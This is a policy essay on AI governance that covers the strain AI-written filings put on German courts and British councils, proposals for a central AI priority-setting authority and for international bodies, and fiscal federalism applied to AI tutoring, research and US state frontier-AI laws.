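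In the state of Hesse, urgent cases may already be delaying ordinary lawsuits. New cases rose by 19 per cent in 2025 while the number of judicial posts in the lower courts stayed at 82, according to Hessisches Landessozialgericht's *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026). Judges dealt with urgent cases in 1.2 months, down from 1.5, but ordinary lawsuits took 20.7 months, up from 20. In the first quarter of 2026, there were 46 per cent more new cases than a year earlier.

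Poverty could explain some of this. The president of the Hessian court points to a weak economy and rising living costs as well as to AI. Disputes over basic income for jobseekers rose by 42 per cent in 2025, compared with 11 per cent for health insurance. That gap could mean more people were short of money, but it also fits greater use of AI, since people who cannot afford a lawyer may have the most reason to use a chatbot. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that urgent applications against jobcentres, the offices that pay basic income, rose by 125 per cent between January and July 2026 from the same months of 2025. The study behind that figure suggests financial pressure as a possible cause. A reform of the benefit took effect in July 2026, too late to explain most of the increase. Nobody can yet say how much each cause contributed, because the courts do not count AI-written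 filings.

### British councils and complaints bodies

The British figures are patchier, and most of the increases are smaller. In May 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees freedom of information law, said that public authorities were receiving more AI-generated requests and more complex requests, some of which misquote the law. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) announces advice for staff but no change in what they must do.

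*Drowning in AI tide*, an article by Peters in the local government magazine The MJ, gives figures for two councils. Merton reported a 7 per cent rise in information requests. Telford & Wrekin received 1,338 in a year, up 6 per cent, which is about 76 extra requests, or three a fortnight. An increase of this size is unlikely to overwhelm a council unless each request also takes longer to answer.

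In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad upward trend in complaints. Rosenbaum calls the evidence for AI's role circumstantial and allows that people may simply have more to complain about.

A single campaign can have a more sudden effect. Peters reports that one planning application in Manchester attracted at least 1,588 objections from a campaign that used AI. He describes AI's role as confirmed but does not say who confirmed it or how many people took part. If a planning officer spent five minutes on each objection, reading them all would take 132 hours, or more than three working weeks. Officers can deal with copies of the same letter together, but this is harder when a chatbot words the same argument differently in each one.

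In planning, unlike in a benefit appeal, one side wins only if the other loses, so both have a reason to send more letters. If the developer's supporters responded with 2,000 letters, the officer would have 3,588 to read and would know no more about what residents want. mySociety therefore recommends changing such procedures so that the number of submissions no longer counts as a sign of public feeling.

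### Fees, limits and extra capacity

Governments can discourage requests or increase their capacity to handle them. The table lists the main options, largely following Schmitz and colleagues. Triage here means sorting requests by type or urgency before anyone decides them.

| Response | How fast | Whom it shuts out, or what limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fast where a payment system exists | People with little money; many countries forbid fees for welfare claims |
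| Limits on requests per person | Fast if the service can check identity | People with several genuine problems; does not shorten long requests |
| In-person steps | Fast | People who are ill, live far away or cannot leave work |
| More staff | Slow when budgets are tight | Shuts nobody out, but the cost continues after the surge |
| AI triage | Fairly fast for one step, slow for whole decisions | People whom the system misjudges; the law often restricts automated decisions |
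| Redesigned service | Years, often with new legislation | People who cannot use digital forms, unless staff help them |

Governments had responded in just over half of the 84 cases, often only with guidance on using AI. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, made access harder in 14 and made small changes to the service in 13. In the Netherlands, where firms file objections to property valuations for owners, a reform stopped the firms from collecting fees on some kinds of request. Japanese authorities blocked submissions from certain internet addresses to a public consultation.

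In November 2026 the justice ministers of Germany's states called for measures against AI-written urgent applications, and taz reported that the measures could include a fee. Saxony's minister was considering a fee for lawsuits after filings of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026).

Suppose the fee is 50 euros and the disputed benefit is worth 600. A claimant with a one-in-three chance of winning can expect 200 euros on average, so paying the fee makes sense. A claimant with a one-in-twenty chance can expect only 30, so the fee discourages a weak case, as intended. But the first claimant may not have 50 euros, particularly if the jobcentre has just stopped their payments. The courts could exempt poor claimants, but that would exempt nearly everyone in disputes over basic income, so the fee would deter few of the applications that led ministers to propose it.

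Closing an online channel may only postpone demand. Rosenbaum notes that the British Pensions Ombudsman's online form was unavailable for a time in 2023, and complaints surged when it returned. Some English councils are considering word limits, or asking residents to explain their problem aloud. A word limit deals directly with length, but it could hurt someone whose case is complicated.

People in local government disagree about how much AI can help them handle these requests. Peters quotes the head of an association of council lawyers, who thinks using AI to respond does not necessarily work, and an official at a London innovation office, who expects that costs won't rise if councils use agents too. Both could be right about different tasks. Software that summarises a 300-page filing for a judge could save hours at little risk, provided the judge can check the summary against the original,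 but letting software reject the claim is much harder to defend.

Redesigning how people file requests could prevent some unnecessary ones. The German judges' association says that chatbots sometimes advise people to file an urgent application before they have even applied to the jobcentre. An online form could start by checking whether they have applied, and direct those who haven't to the jobcentre. The association wants this kind of digital access, with human help for those who need it. Courts may need new legislation even to test it. In June 2026 the state justice ministers supported clauses that would let the specialist courts experiment with new procedures (Justizministerkonferenz, *Experimentierklauseln in den Prozessordnungen der Fachgerichtsbarkeiten*, 2026).

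### People who could not claim before

Part of the extra demand comes from people whom the old system had failed. Sell reports that in 2025 about one in three completed lawsuits against German jobcentres led to at least a partial correction, and that administrative mistakes or omissions accounted for half of the successful objections. A free chatbot may be the only legal help available to someone whose rent money a jobcentre has wrongly withheld. Rosenbaum adds that American experience suggests AI may be particularly useful to people less proficient in English.

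The new cases may be weaker on average than the old ones. In Saxony, claimants succeeded in 21.22 per cent of the lawsuits that ended in a ruling in 2025, down from 23.35 per cent in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. If the number of rulings had grown by 10 per cent, as lawsuits did nationally, almost the same number of claimants would have won in both years. But the rate also changed by about two points between earlier years, and it leaves out 1,403 cases in which the authorities gave in before a ruling. Nobody has published the success rate of AI-written claims, the most useful figure for deciding whether to discourage such claims.

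Schmitz and colleagues expect existing responses to stop most cases of flooding and think acute collapse is unlikely. Some courts have coped with more cases. Sozialgericht Detmold's *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025* shows 11 per cent more new cases but a slightly smaller backlog at the end of the year. The president of Germany's Federal Social Court is more worried. In an interview reported by Rath (2026) in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, the president warned of a blockage of the justice system. Agents that can file a claim and pursue it for weeks would also remove work that chatbot users still have to do.

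Schmitz and colleagues are more concerned that governments will choose fees and other barriers because nothing else works quickly enough once a surge has begun. They recommend that governments identify their most exposed services now, connect them to digital identity systems, and find out which responses the law allows.

### Where the strain falls

The strain falls on individual courts, councils and agencies, and it varies a good deal even between neighbours. The courts in Detmold and Duisburg are in the same German state and had similar growth in new cases, yet the backlog shrank at one and grew at the other. National governments may know little about the strain. When members of parliament asked whether AI-written filings were also increasing in other branches of the German courts, the federal government replied that it had no concrete findings. Yet a local court cannot introduce a fee,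 rewrite its procedural code or create posts for judges. English councils have more freedom to experiment, but a digital specialist interviewed by Peters complained that they all seem to be running trials in isolation.

No study has measured how much time floods of AI-written requests take away from officials' long-term planning. They probably take some, because officials are legally required to respond to urgent applications and information requests, while long-term planning can usually wait. A surge of requests can therefore change an agency's priorities without anyone deciding to change them.

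Suppose the benefits agency has ten people designing a new claims system, which they expect to finish in two years. Appeals double, and the head of the agency moves six of the designers to the backlog. That is reasonable for anyone with deadlines to meet, but the remaining four will need five years to finish, and until then the agency will have to handle any further surges with the old system.

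## The argument for a central priority-setting authority

The case for a central authority combines a claim about AI with several claims about governments. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Which benefits and harms of AI arrive first depends on choices that people make now.
2. Firms and agencies that do not coordinate will neglect some valuable outcomes and duplicate work on others.
3. Governments under strain will choose worse later, so they should set their aims early.
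4. One body can choose better than many.
5. Others will follow that body's decisions.

Therefore governments should soon give one body the authority to set priorities among AI outcomes.

Most advocates defend only part of this argument. Premises 1 and 2 would justify some kind of public action, but a subsidy might be enough. Premise 5 matters mainly between states, because a parliament can order its own agencies to comply. If each premise were 80 per cent likely and independent of the rest, the chance that all five were true would be only 33 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because a body that chooses well will find it easier to attract followers and so the premises aren't independent, but the conclusion can still be fairly doubtful even if each premise is plausible.

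### Whether choices now change what arrives first

The order in which tools arrive matters most for attack and defence. Suppose software that finds security flaws in hospital computers appears in March, and software that repairs them appears in December. Hospitals are exposed for nine months, but if the repair software came first, they might not be exposed at all. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do AI research, raises the concern that faster progress could bring tools for attack before the defences against them.

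Governments have influenced the development of AI before. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) points out that American government grants paid for the graduate research of Google's founders and for the research that led to Siri, Apple's voice assistant. A driverless car competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped attract large corporate investment.

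Premise 1 is more convincing about the use of AI than about its invention. Technical progress now settles much of the order in which capabilities are invented. A company that trains a better general-purpose model gets better tutoring, better diagnosis and more convincing fraud from the same training run, so a government cannot get the first two without the third. Governments have more control over when people can use a capability. For example, a model that can draft benefit decisions is no use to an agency until the agency connects it to its records.

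Even a government that changed the order might not get the safety it wanted. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on faster development of defensive technology, because the defences would have to work in every relevant domain. A country with excellent protection against cyberattacks could still be vulnerable to a biological attack. This limitation seems to justify expecting less from defensive priorities, but not doing without them.

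### Neglected outcomes and duplicated work

Brundage and Bryson expect private firms to neglect uses of AI, such as relieving poverty or treating rare diseases, that do not quickly save money or support a business. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to reach some markets and which more than a billion people still lacked when they wrote. There is already a similar gap in health data. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reports in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) that around half of the leading health data sets come from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. A company has little reason to collect records from clinics whose patients could not afford its product.

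Duplication is harder to judge. If four agencies each pay $2 million to test the same model for the same errors, the country spends $8 million on something it could have had for $2 million. But duplicating research can be worthwhile because research often fails. If one team has a 40 per cent chance of building a useful diagnostic tool, two teams working independently have a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A planner who cancels the second team as a duplicate saves its budget but lowers the chance of success by 24 percentage points. If both teams use the same method and data, however, they will probably fail together, and the planner is right to cancel one. A planner needs to know the projects well to tell these cases apart.

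A government can also fill gaps without ranking every priority. Brundage and Bryson suggest an AI Extension Service, modelled on the public agencies that advise American farmers and manufacturers. Its experts would help charities, local governments and small businesses use AI where companies see no profit. The service would need a budget and some idea of whom to help first, but it would not have to decide whether schools matter more than hospitals. Premise 2 is therefore a stronger argument for public money than for a single authority.

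### Strain as a reason to decide early

According to the argument from strain, it would be better for officials to decide what AI should do for the country while things are calm. Automation could plausibly reduce tax revenue relative to the economy, while AI-written appeals pile up in courts and agencies and officials spend their days on whatever has a deadline. If they put off the decision until then, they would have less money and less time to think.

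Several people who study AI governance argue for acting early. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, argue that it is almost always cheaper to build guardrails before a disaster than to repair the damage afterwards. The UN advisory body, in which both took part, warned that a response to a visible threat might come too late because AI systems are fast and opaque. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, stress that capable institutions take a long time to build. A government that waits until the risks and benefits are obvious will not have finished hiring the staff it needs by the time it has to act.

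However, Winter and Bullock want governments to hold back on most restrictions while they acquire staff, legal powers to collect information, and the ability to test advanced models. Acting on incomplete information could lock in bad rules. Their subject is regulation, but the same distinction applies to budgets. A government could hire people who can compare diagnosis with tutoring and keep both options open, instead of committing to diagnosis for five years. Brundage and Bryson likewise advise governments to prepare for a range of futures rather than pick one.

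Whether a government should commit early depends on how much strain harms its judgement and how much it would learn by waiting. Suppose a minister has $100 million to spend on either diagnosis or tutoring. One will produce 100 units of benefit and the other 20, but nobody can yet tell which. Committing now gives 60 units on average. In a year the evidence will be clear, but the delay will have reduced either benefit by a fifth. Waiting is therefore better if the minister then reads the evidence correctly, which gives 80 units. If the minister is so overwhelmed that the choice is no better than a coin toss, waiting gives only 48 on average, and committing now is better. The two strategies are equally good if the minister would have about a 69 per cent chance of choosing correctly after waiting.

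Nobody has measured where real governments would fall on that scale. The severity of the strain is also uncertain, since faster growth could ease public debt and existing responses may be enough to handle most floods of AI-written requests. Premise 3 holds only if the strain would be bad enough to ruin later decisions and enough is known today to make good ones. Both conditions could hold for benefit processing, where delays are already visible and a better system would help in almost any scenario. They are less likely to hold for choices that depend on what AI can do in three years.

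Even where early action makes sense, strain is only a partial argument for a central authority. It best supports holding a financial reserve nationally, because a national government can usually borrow in a slump, while American states have to keep their operating budgets close to balance. One team could also build software that checks whether an appeal is complete and give it to every court.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* (2026) makes a similar case to low- and middle-income countries. It recommends that governments with little money to spare put responsibility for digital change at the centre of government, move money within existing budgets and stop launching pilots with no path to wider use. Yet it would leave oversight of AI to the regulators and ministries responsible for each sector, which is a reasonable division and far from having one body decide everything.

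Strain may also weaken the centre itself. The finance ministry loses revenue, and the cabinet has to respond to job losses. A new authority would have to compete for specialists with the agencies and with companies that can pay far more. It would also be an easy target for cuts, because politicians who must choose between a planning office and unemployment benefits will probably cut the planning office. The authority could therefore lose its staff at the start of the difficult period it was set up to guide the country through.

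Much of the strain falls on local bodies, and some are affected more than others. A national decision to put Germany's social courts first would give Duisburg, where the backlog grew, the same priority as Detmold, where it shrank. The federal government also could not have ranked the other branches of the courts by need, because it knew so little about AI-written filings there. In a case like this, central government could usefully start by paying for better figures.

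### Better choices and willing followers

The best argument for premise 4 is that expertise is scarce. When drivers reported unintended acceleration in their Toyotas, the US Department of Transportation needed NASA's help to investigate the control systems. Brundage and Bryson used this example to argue for a Federal AI and Robotics Commission, building on a proposal by the legal scholar Ryan Calo. A single body can also make comparisons that nobody else has a reason to make. The health service may know what another 10 million hours of chip time would do for diagnosis, but it has no reason to ask whether the security service could use them better.

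Some people who work on AI safety want one shared public plan for their whole field, so that everyone can see which problems are being neglected. For example, researchers might invent a reliable way to control very capable AI systems while nobody works out how to get every developer to use it. Funders who saw that gap in the plan could move money towards it. Supporters expect the first version to be flawed and want people to keep revising it. The main risk is that funders would treat a provisional plan as settled and reject unusual projects that would have worked.

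A central body may also know a lot about AI but little about a particular service. For example, it may know that a diagnostic model is accurate without knowing which hospitals have surgeons free to treat the patients the model identifies. Any mistake it makes will also apply everywhere. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises a related objection to letting one institution choose the values that developers build into AI models, because the resulting uniform systems would suit particular communities poorly. Brundage and Bryson want a commission, but even they think putting all of a government's AI experts in one place would be undesirable.

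Premise 5 is fairly easy to satisfy inside a state if the authority controls money or has legal backing. Between states, an authority needs something to offer. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes one possible inducement. Altman, who runs OpenAI, wants a forum that would make advanced AI available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules". One precedent he draws on is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which shares the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology in exchange for guarantees that countries will not use it for weapons.

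The UN advisory body doubts that the nuclear comparison is a close one. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and AI weapons may be neither. Inspectors can visit an enrichment plant, but it is much harder to tell from outside a data centre what a company is training there. A country that can get a good enough model elsewhere also has less reason to accept anyone's conditions.

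Governments also disagree on whom to follow. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, China wants a global organisation that is open to all countries and not led by the United States. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported that the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed, was founded in July. It had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to approve the agreement establishing it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

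The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) finds no consensus among governments and companies about the risks of AI, the safeguards it needs or who should set them. They would probably find it even harder to agree on which benefits to pursue first. Two governments may both want to stop terrorists from designing a virus, but one may most need tutoring software and the other diagnostic software.

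### Proposals that set aims and proposals that police risk

Most prominent proposals would give a central body power over dangerous AI systems, but few would let it choose which benefits to pursue first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plans of three company heads: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. All three want outsiders to test the most capable models before release, and want the United States to take the lead. The table lists their plans alongside proposals from researchers and the UN.

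| Proposal | Who decides | What it decides | Power | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission and extension service (Brundage and Bryson) | US federal agencies | How to coordinate AI policy; whom to help use AI | Coordination and technical help | Sets some aims |
| AI office and global fund (UN High-level Advisory Body on AI) | A small UN office and an independent board | Yearly list of investment areas; who gets computing and data | Control of the fund only | Sets aims |
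| Shared AI safety plan | People in the field | Which safety problems need more work | None, unless funders follow it | Sets aims within safety |
| International agency (discussed by the same UN body) | Member states | Safety norms; whether states comply | Monitoring, verification and enforcement | Polices risk |
| Altman's forum | A US-led group of governments and experts | Safety standards; who gets advanced AI | Access to models | Polices risk |
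| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Whether new models pass review | Voluntary at first, possibly a condition of sale later | Polices risk |
| Amodei's agency | The US government | Whether a company may release a model | Can block release | Polices risk |
| International AI agency (Chesterman and Hall) | An independent, globally representative body | Shared evidence; testing and reporting standards | Standards and advice | Mostly polices risk |

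The UN advisory body considered an agency in 2024 and decided not to recommend one. It found that nobody had yet made the case for enforcement powers and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. It thought this could change, for example, if developers were close to building systems that nobody could control. The small office it recommended instead would have much less power but would come closer to setting priorities. Each year the office would publish a list of priority investment areas to guide the global fund, which could pay for computing to build small models that train farmers in their own language. The body hoped the list would guide other investors too, but no government would have to change its budget in response.

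OpenAI suggested a global body to govern AI in May 2026, just before a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported that the company would support a US-led body with China as a member. The body could begin by linking the American government's AI testing centre with similar institutes abroad. White House officials had previously indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI. In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) set out OpenAI's preferred route, in which American states pass matching laws, Congress turns them into a national standard and the global framework builds on that standard.

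Altman's forum would affect priorities even though its stated purpose is safety. If it decided which countries could use the best models, it would also influence whose hospitals got good diagnostic software first. Hassabis's body could also affect timing. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), companies would share new models with it 30 days before launch, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. A slowdown would delay the models' useful applications along with the dangerous ones.

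Chesterman and Hall say their agency should help the world capture AI's benefits and share them more fairly. But the tasks they list are keeping a global evidence base, supporting common standards for testing and incident reports, helping governments regulate, and hosting a forum for sharing information about serious risks. None of these would let the agency choose between benefits, and it would not license every model. A coalition of willing countries could start it without waiting for the United States or China, which makes the plan more practical but limits how much the agency could require of anyone.

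A few other proposals deal more directly with what AI should achieve. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes that people set and fund shared research goals while AI agents decide how to pursue them. Several funders could run such a scheme as easily as one. The winning entry at a hackathon held by the Foresight Institute (2024), a technology non-profit, sketched a Flourishing Foundation that would measure how AI products affect people's well-being and certify the good ones. Its influence would depend on whether buyers cared about the certificate. Chatham House describes a proposal for an international coalition, inspired by the European particle physics laboratory CERN, that would pool resources for AI research.

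Governments have also agreed on some aims without creating an authority. Daws (2026), in *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*, reports on the Kyoto Vision, a shared agenda that covers access to data, computing and research integrity. These are conditions for doing good science with AI, but a government could endorse all of them without deciding whether to fund cancer research before fusion.

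### How an authority would divide the budget

None of these proposals would let one body divide money among health, schools, welfare and security. The Genesis Mission is the closest working model, although it covers only science. The Trump administration's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) gave the Secretary of Energy 90 days to identify available federal computing and 270 days to try to demonstrate a shared platform on at least one challenge. Officials must update the list of challenges every year. In March 2026, the department offered research teams $293 million, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026). Spread evenly over 20 challenges, that would be less than $15 million each.

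An authority for the imaginary country, with $1 billion and 100 million hours of chip time, could follow a similar timetable. It would first ask the four agencies what they want to achieve, what it would cost, how many staff they have and how anyone could check the result. Suppose their requests come to $1.2 billion and 130 million hours. The authority has to cut $200 million and 30 million hours, and more because it also wants a reserve.

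| Purpose | Requested | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | $350 million, 60 million hours | $250 million, 40 million hours |
| Tutoring | $250 million, 30 million hours | $100 million, 15 million hours |
| Benefit processing | $300 million, 5 million hours | $300 million, 5 million hours |
| Defence against misuse | $300 million, 35 million hours | $250 million, 30 million hours |
| Reserve | None | $100 million, 10 million hours |

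The authority has put benefit processing first because claimants are waiting 60 days for a decision. It has cut tutoring most because trials have not yet shown which software helps pupils. There is no agreed way to compare an earlier cancer diagnosis with receiving rent money a month sooner, so the authority has to make a value judgement and defend it in public.

A simpler arrangement might have given each agency a quarter of everything, or $250 million and 25 million hours. The benefits agency would then have 20 million hours it did not need and be $50 million short. Central planning could correct that, but so could a trade in which the health service paid $50 million for the spare hours. The authority contributes more by deciding whether tutoring should get $100 million or $250 million, which the agencies cannot settle by trading.

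Premise 3 is most convincing when applied to the reserve. Suppose benefit appeals double in the spring. The authority can spend $40 million from the reserve on temporary caseworkers, so the agency doesn't have to move the designers of its new claims system to the backlog. But if the other three agencies also need $40 million each, the reserve covers less than two thirds of the $160 million total. The authority then has to choose among four emergencies in a hurry, which early planning was supposed to prevent.

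Halfway through the year, the authority finds that the health service has used only 8 million of its 40 million hours. It could give some of the rest to the security service, but whether it should depends on the reason for the delay. If the software has failed its early tests, moving the hours makes sense. If hospitals are still converting old scans into a usable format and will need every hour by autumn, taking them away would waste the work already done. The hospitals know which explanation is true, but they have a reason to say they will need the hours either way.

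At the end of the year, someone has to compare the results with the targets. For example, the wait for a benefit decision may have fallen from 60 days to 35, against a target of 20. In the Genesis Mission, the Secretary who draws up the initial list of challenges also writes the annual progress report. An authority that assessed its own work in this way would be tempted to blame the agency for the 15-day shortfall rather than its own ranking. An independent auditor would be more credible, particularly if it could also examine what was lost by cutting tutoring.

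## Differing needs and effects across borders

A province with too few maths teachers may want far more AI tutoring than one with plenty. The authority that divided the imaginary country's budget did not allow for such differences when it picked one sum for tutoring. Letting each province decide would fix that, but provinces have little reason to consider people who live elsewhere. Economists use the term "spillover" for a benefit or harm that falls outside the area of the body that made the decision. In his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*, the economist Wallace Oates explained how to weigh differing needs against spillovers.

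### Oates's theorem

Oates's decentralisation theorem compares local governments that each choose their own level of a service with a central government that provides one level everywhere. Local choice does at least as well if there are no spillovers and no economies of scale (savings from doing something once for many people), the two conditions given in *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (2016). The proof is that any region could choose the uniform level at the same cost, so it will pick a different level only if it prefers that one.

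For example, suppose a region that buys g units of AI tutoring gains a·g − g²/2 after costs, where a measures how much it needs tutoring. The gain is largest when g equals a, because further tutoring costs more than it is worth. A region with a = 2 buys 2 units and gains 2. A region with a = 6 buys 6 units and gains 18, so separate choices yield 20 in total. If the centre has to set one level for both, the best level is 4 units each, which yields 16 in total. All of that goes to the high-need region. The other region gains nothing, because its loss on the 2 extra units cancels its gain from the first 2.

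The loss from uniformity is a quarter of the squared difference between the two needs, so it grows quickly. Needs of 3 and 5 give a loss of 1, needs of 2 and 6 give a loss of 4, and needs of 1 and 7 give a loss of 9. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, notes that the advantage of local choice also depends on how much costs differ between places and how strongly demand responds to price.

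Economies of scale can reverse the result. If the tutoring software costs 5 to set up and each region pays for its own, separate choice yields only 10, while a uniform programme with one set-up cost yields 11. Sharing the software but letting each region buy a different amount of tutoring yields 15. Economies of scale are often a reason to share a system without giving everyone the same amount of it.

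Suppose each unit of tutoring also gives the other region a benefit s, perhaps because well-taught pupils move there to work. The ideal level in each region rises to a + s, but a region that counts only its own gain still buys a. Separate choice therefore loses s² in total against the ideal. The best uniform level, chosen with the spillover in mind, still loses 4, so uniformity does better only when s exceeds 2. That condition is demanding, because at s = 2 a unit of tutoring in one region benefits the other as much as the low-need region benefits from its own first unit.

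The rule extends to any number of regions. Uniform provision does better if a unit's total benefit to outsiders exceeds the standard deviation of the regions' needs. More complicated models can give different results. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that more spillover can even narrow the gap between central and local choice if local governments spend more than the central one.

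The centre can avoid both losses by paying each region a matching grant, which tops up local spending in proportion to what the region spends itself. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, explain that the rate should rise with the size of the spillover. In the example with s = 3, a grant of 3 per unit leads the regions to buy 5 and 9 units, which are the ideal amounts. The centre has to estimate s, but it doesn't need to know either region's a. The grants cost 42. Taxpayers in the two regions pay this and the regions receive it, so it cancels out of the total if the taxes do no damage of their own. Neighbours could in theory pay each other directly, and in some models this removes the need for a centre, but Agrawal and colleagues think these models are probably exceptions.

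### A centre that can treat regions differently

A central government doesn't obviously have to treat every region alike. Most governments, for example, spend more per person on clearing snow in the mountains than on the coast. But Oates gives two reasons to expect uniformity. Central officials may not know what each region needs, and even if they did, they would face political pressure to treat everyone equally.

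Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, drop the assumption that a central government must provide the same level everywhere. A well-meaning centre that knew each region's needs and could set a different level for each would always reach the ideal, whatever the size of the spillovers. The case for local choice then has to rest on politics. Besley and Coate argue that sharing the cost of local spending creates conflict between regions, which their representatives bring into the legislature.

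In the example, tutoring has a benefit of a·g and a cost of g²/2, with spillovers left out for now. If the two regions split every bill equally, each pays only half the cost of its own tutoring. A representative of the high-need region who controls the decision will give that region 12 units, twice what it would have bought with its own money, and the other region none. The first region gains 36 and the second loses 36, so the total gain is zero, compared with 20 when the regions choose separately. The total is also zero if the low-need region is in control.

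Spillovers make this centre less wasteful, because whichever region is in control then also wants some tutoring in the other region. The table shows the total gain under each arrangement.

| Spillover s | Separate choice | Best uniform level | One region controls a flexible centre | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 28 | 25 | 16 | 29 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 40 |
| 3 | 44 | 49 | 48 | 53 |

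The flexible centre does better than separate choice when s exceeds 2.5. So the practical rule is still, as in Besley and Coate's own model, that the regions should decide if spillovers are weak and the centre should decide if they are strong enough.

More cooperative representatives would not necessarily help. If they agree to maximise their joint gain, voters can exploit this by electing someone who wants more tutoring than they do, since the other region will pay half. In the example without spillovers, the two electorates would choose representatives who behave as if a were 4 and 12, and the total gain would again be zero. For the same reason, Besley and Coate find that local choice can be better even for regions with identical needs, which never happens in Oates's version if there is any spillover.

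These are extreme cases, and real governments have ways to limit the damage. A formula that tied tutoring money to pupil numbers and teacher vacancies would leave representatives with less to fight over. Some evidence also suggests that local control changes what governments buy. Agrawal and colleagues describe a reform in Bolivia that gave localities larger grants and more say over investment, after which investment matched local demand better. In Norway, municipal spending began to respond to local demand after the central government relaxed its rules on how municipalities divided a fixed grant among services. Neither study measured whether people ended up better off, but both suggest that central rules had kept spending from reflecting real differences between places.

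### Tutoring, research and catastrophic misuse

School tutoring looks like a local decision, because provinces differ in their languages, curricula and supply of teachers, and most of the benefit goes to local pupils and families. Other provinces benefit somewhat when pupils move there, but probably not enough to justify the same number of tutoring hours everywhere. The provinces could still share the cost of building and testing the software.

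A province may buy little tutoring because it is poor, in which case a low value of a reflects its budget more than its pupils' needs. A fixed grant to poor provinces would help and still let them decide what to buy. Oates points out that such grants are a blunt way to reduce inequality, since some of the money comes from poor households in rich areas and goes to rich households in poor ones.

Shared research is different because anyone can use the results. For example, a set of anonymised medical scans might cost $10 million to assemble and be worth $3 million to each of ten provinces. The country would gain $20 million overall, but no province would pay for the scans on its own. The central government could buy them, or it could cover 75 per cent of the cost, which would reduce a single province's share to $2.5 million. The second approach lets a province with a good research hospital propose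 and run the project. If hospitals abroad could use the scans too, the same reasoning would support sharing the cost between countries.

The case for common action is strongest for protection against catastrophic misuse, such as someone using an AI model to design a dangerous virus. Suppose nine provinces require developers to test models for this risk before release, and the tenth does not. A developer can release an untested model in the tenth province, and people everywhere can use it. Protection then depends on the weakest rule, whereas in Oates's example every region's contribution adds to the total. Needs also differ less, since an epidemic would be a disaster in any province, although people may disagree about how much cost or delay to accept to prevent one.

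This supports a national minimum, which is weaker than a uniform rule. If one province demands an extra test, it may make people in the other nine safer too, but it may also delay a useful model for all of them. Some protective work is local in any case, since a hospital near a large airport needs a different outbreak plan from one in a remote valley.

### Subsidiarity

The European Union has a principle called subsidiarity for deciding such questions. Agrawal and colleagues describe it as a compromise in which member states keep their autonomy unless they explicitly consider an EU policy necessary. In effect, whoever wants to centralise has the burden of proof.

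Subsidiarity is mainly a legal and political idea, and Agrawal and colleagues doubt that it gives a clear economic answer about who should do what. Oates's more specific guideline assigns a service to the lowest level of government whose territory covers its benefits and costs. By that test, tutoring would go to provinces or school districts, and research to a national government or a group of countries. National governments would be too small to deal with catastrophic misuse alone, though a national rule would still cover more of the people at risk than a provincial one.

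The guideline is harder to apply when one decision has several effects. A province that buys a tutoring system mainly affects its own pupils, but a security flaw in the system that exposes the records of children elsewhere is a national concern. It would make sense to set the security rule centrally and leave the purchase to the province.

### State AI laws in the United States

American states have begun to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these companies to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require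 yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws have large spillovers. About one in nine Americans lives in California, so most of the people protected if SB 53 prevents a national catastrophe live elsewhere, as do most of the people harmed if it delays AI models or makes them more expensive. In Oates's example, s can be negative as well as positive, and separate choice loses s² either way. Supporters and opponents of state laws can therefore agree that spillovers are large but disagree about whether they lead states to regulate too little or too much.

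There is a good argument for a national standard for frontier models. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, and a virus designed with its help would threaten people in Ohio about as much as people in New York. The office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, says a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, gives a different reason for working with Obernolte on a federal law. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes their first draft as making the leading state requirements national, which would protect people in states that have no such law.

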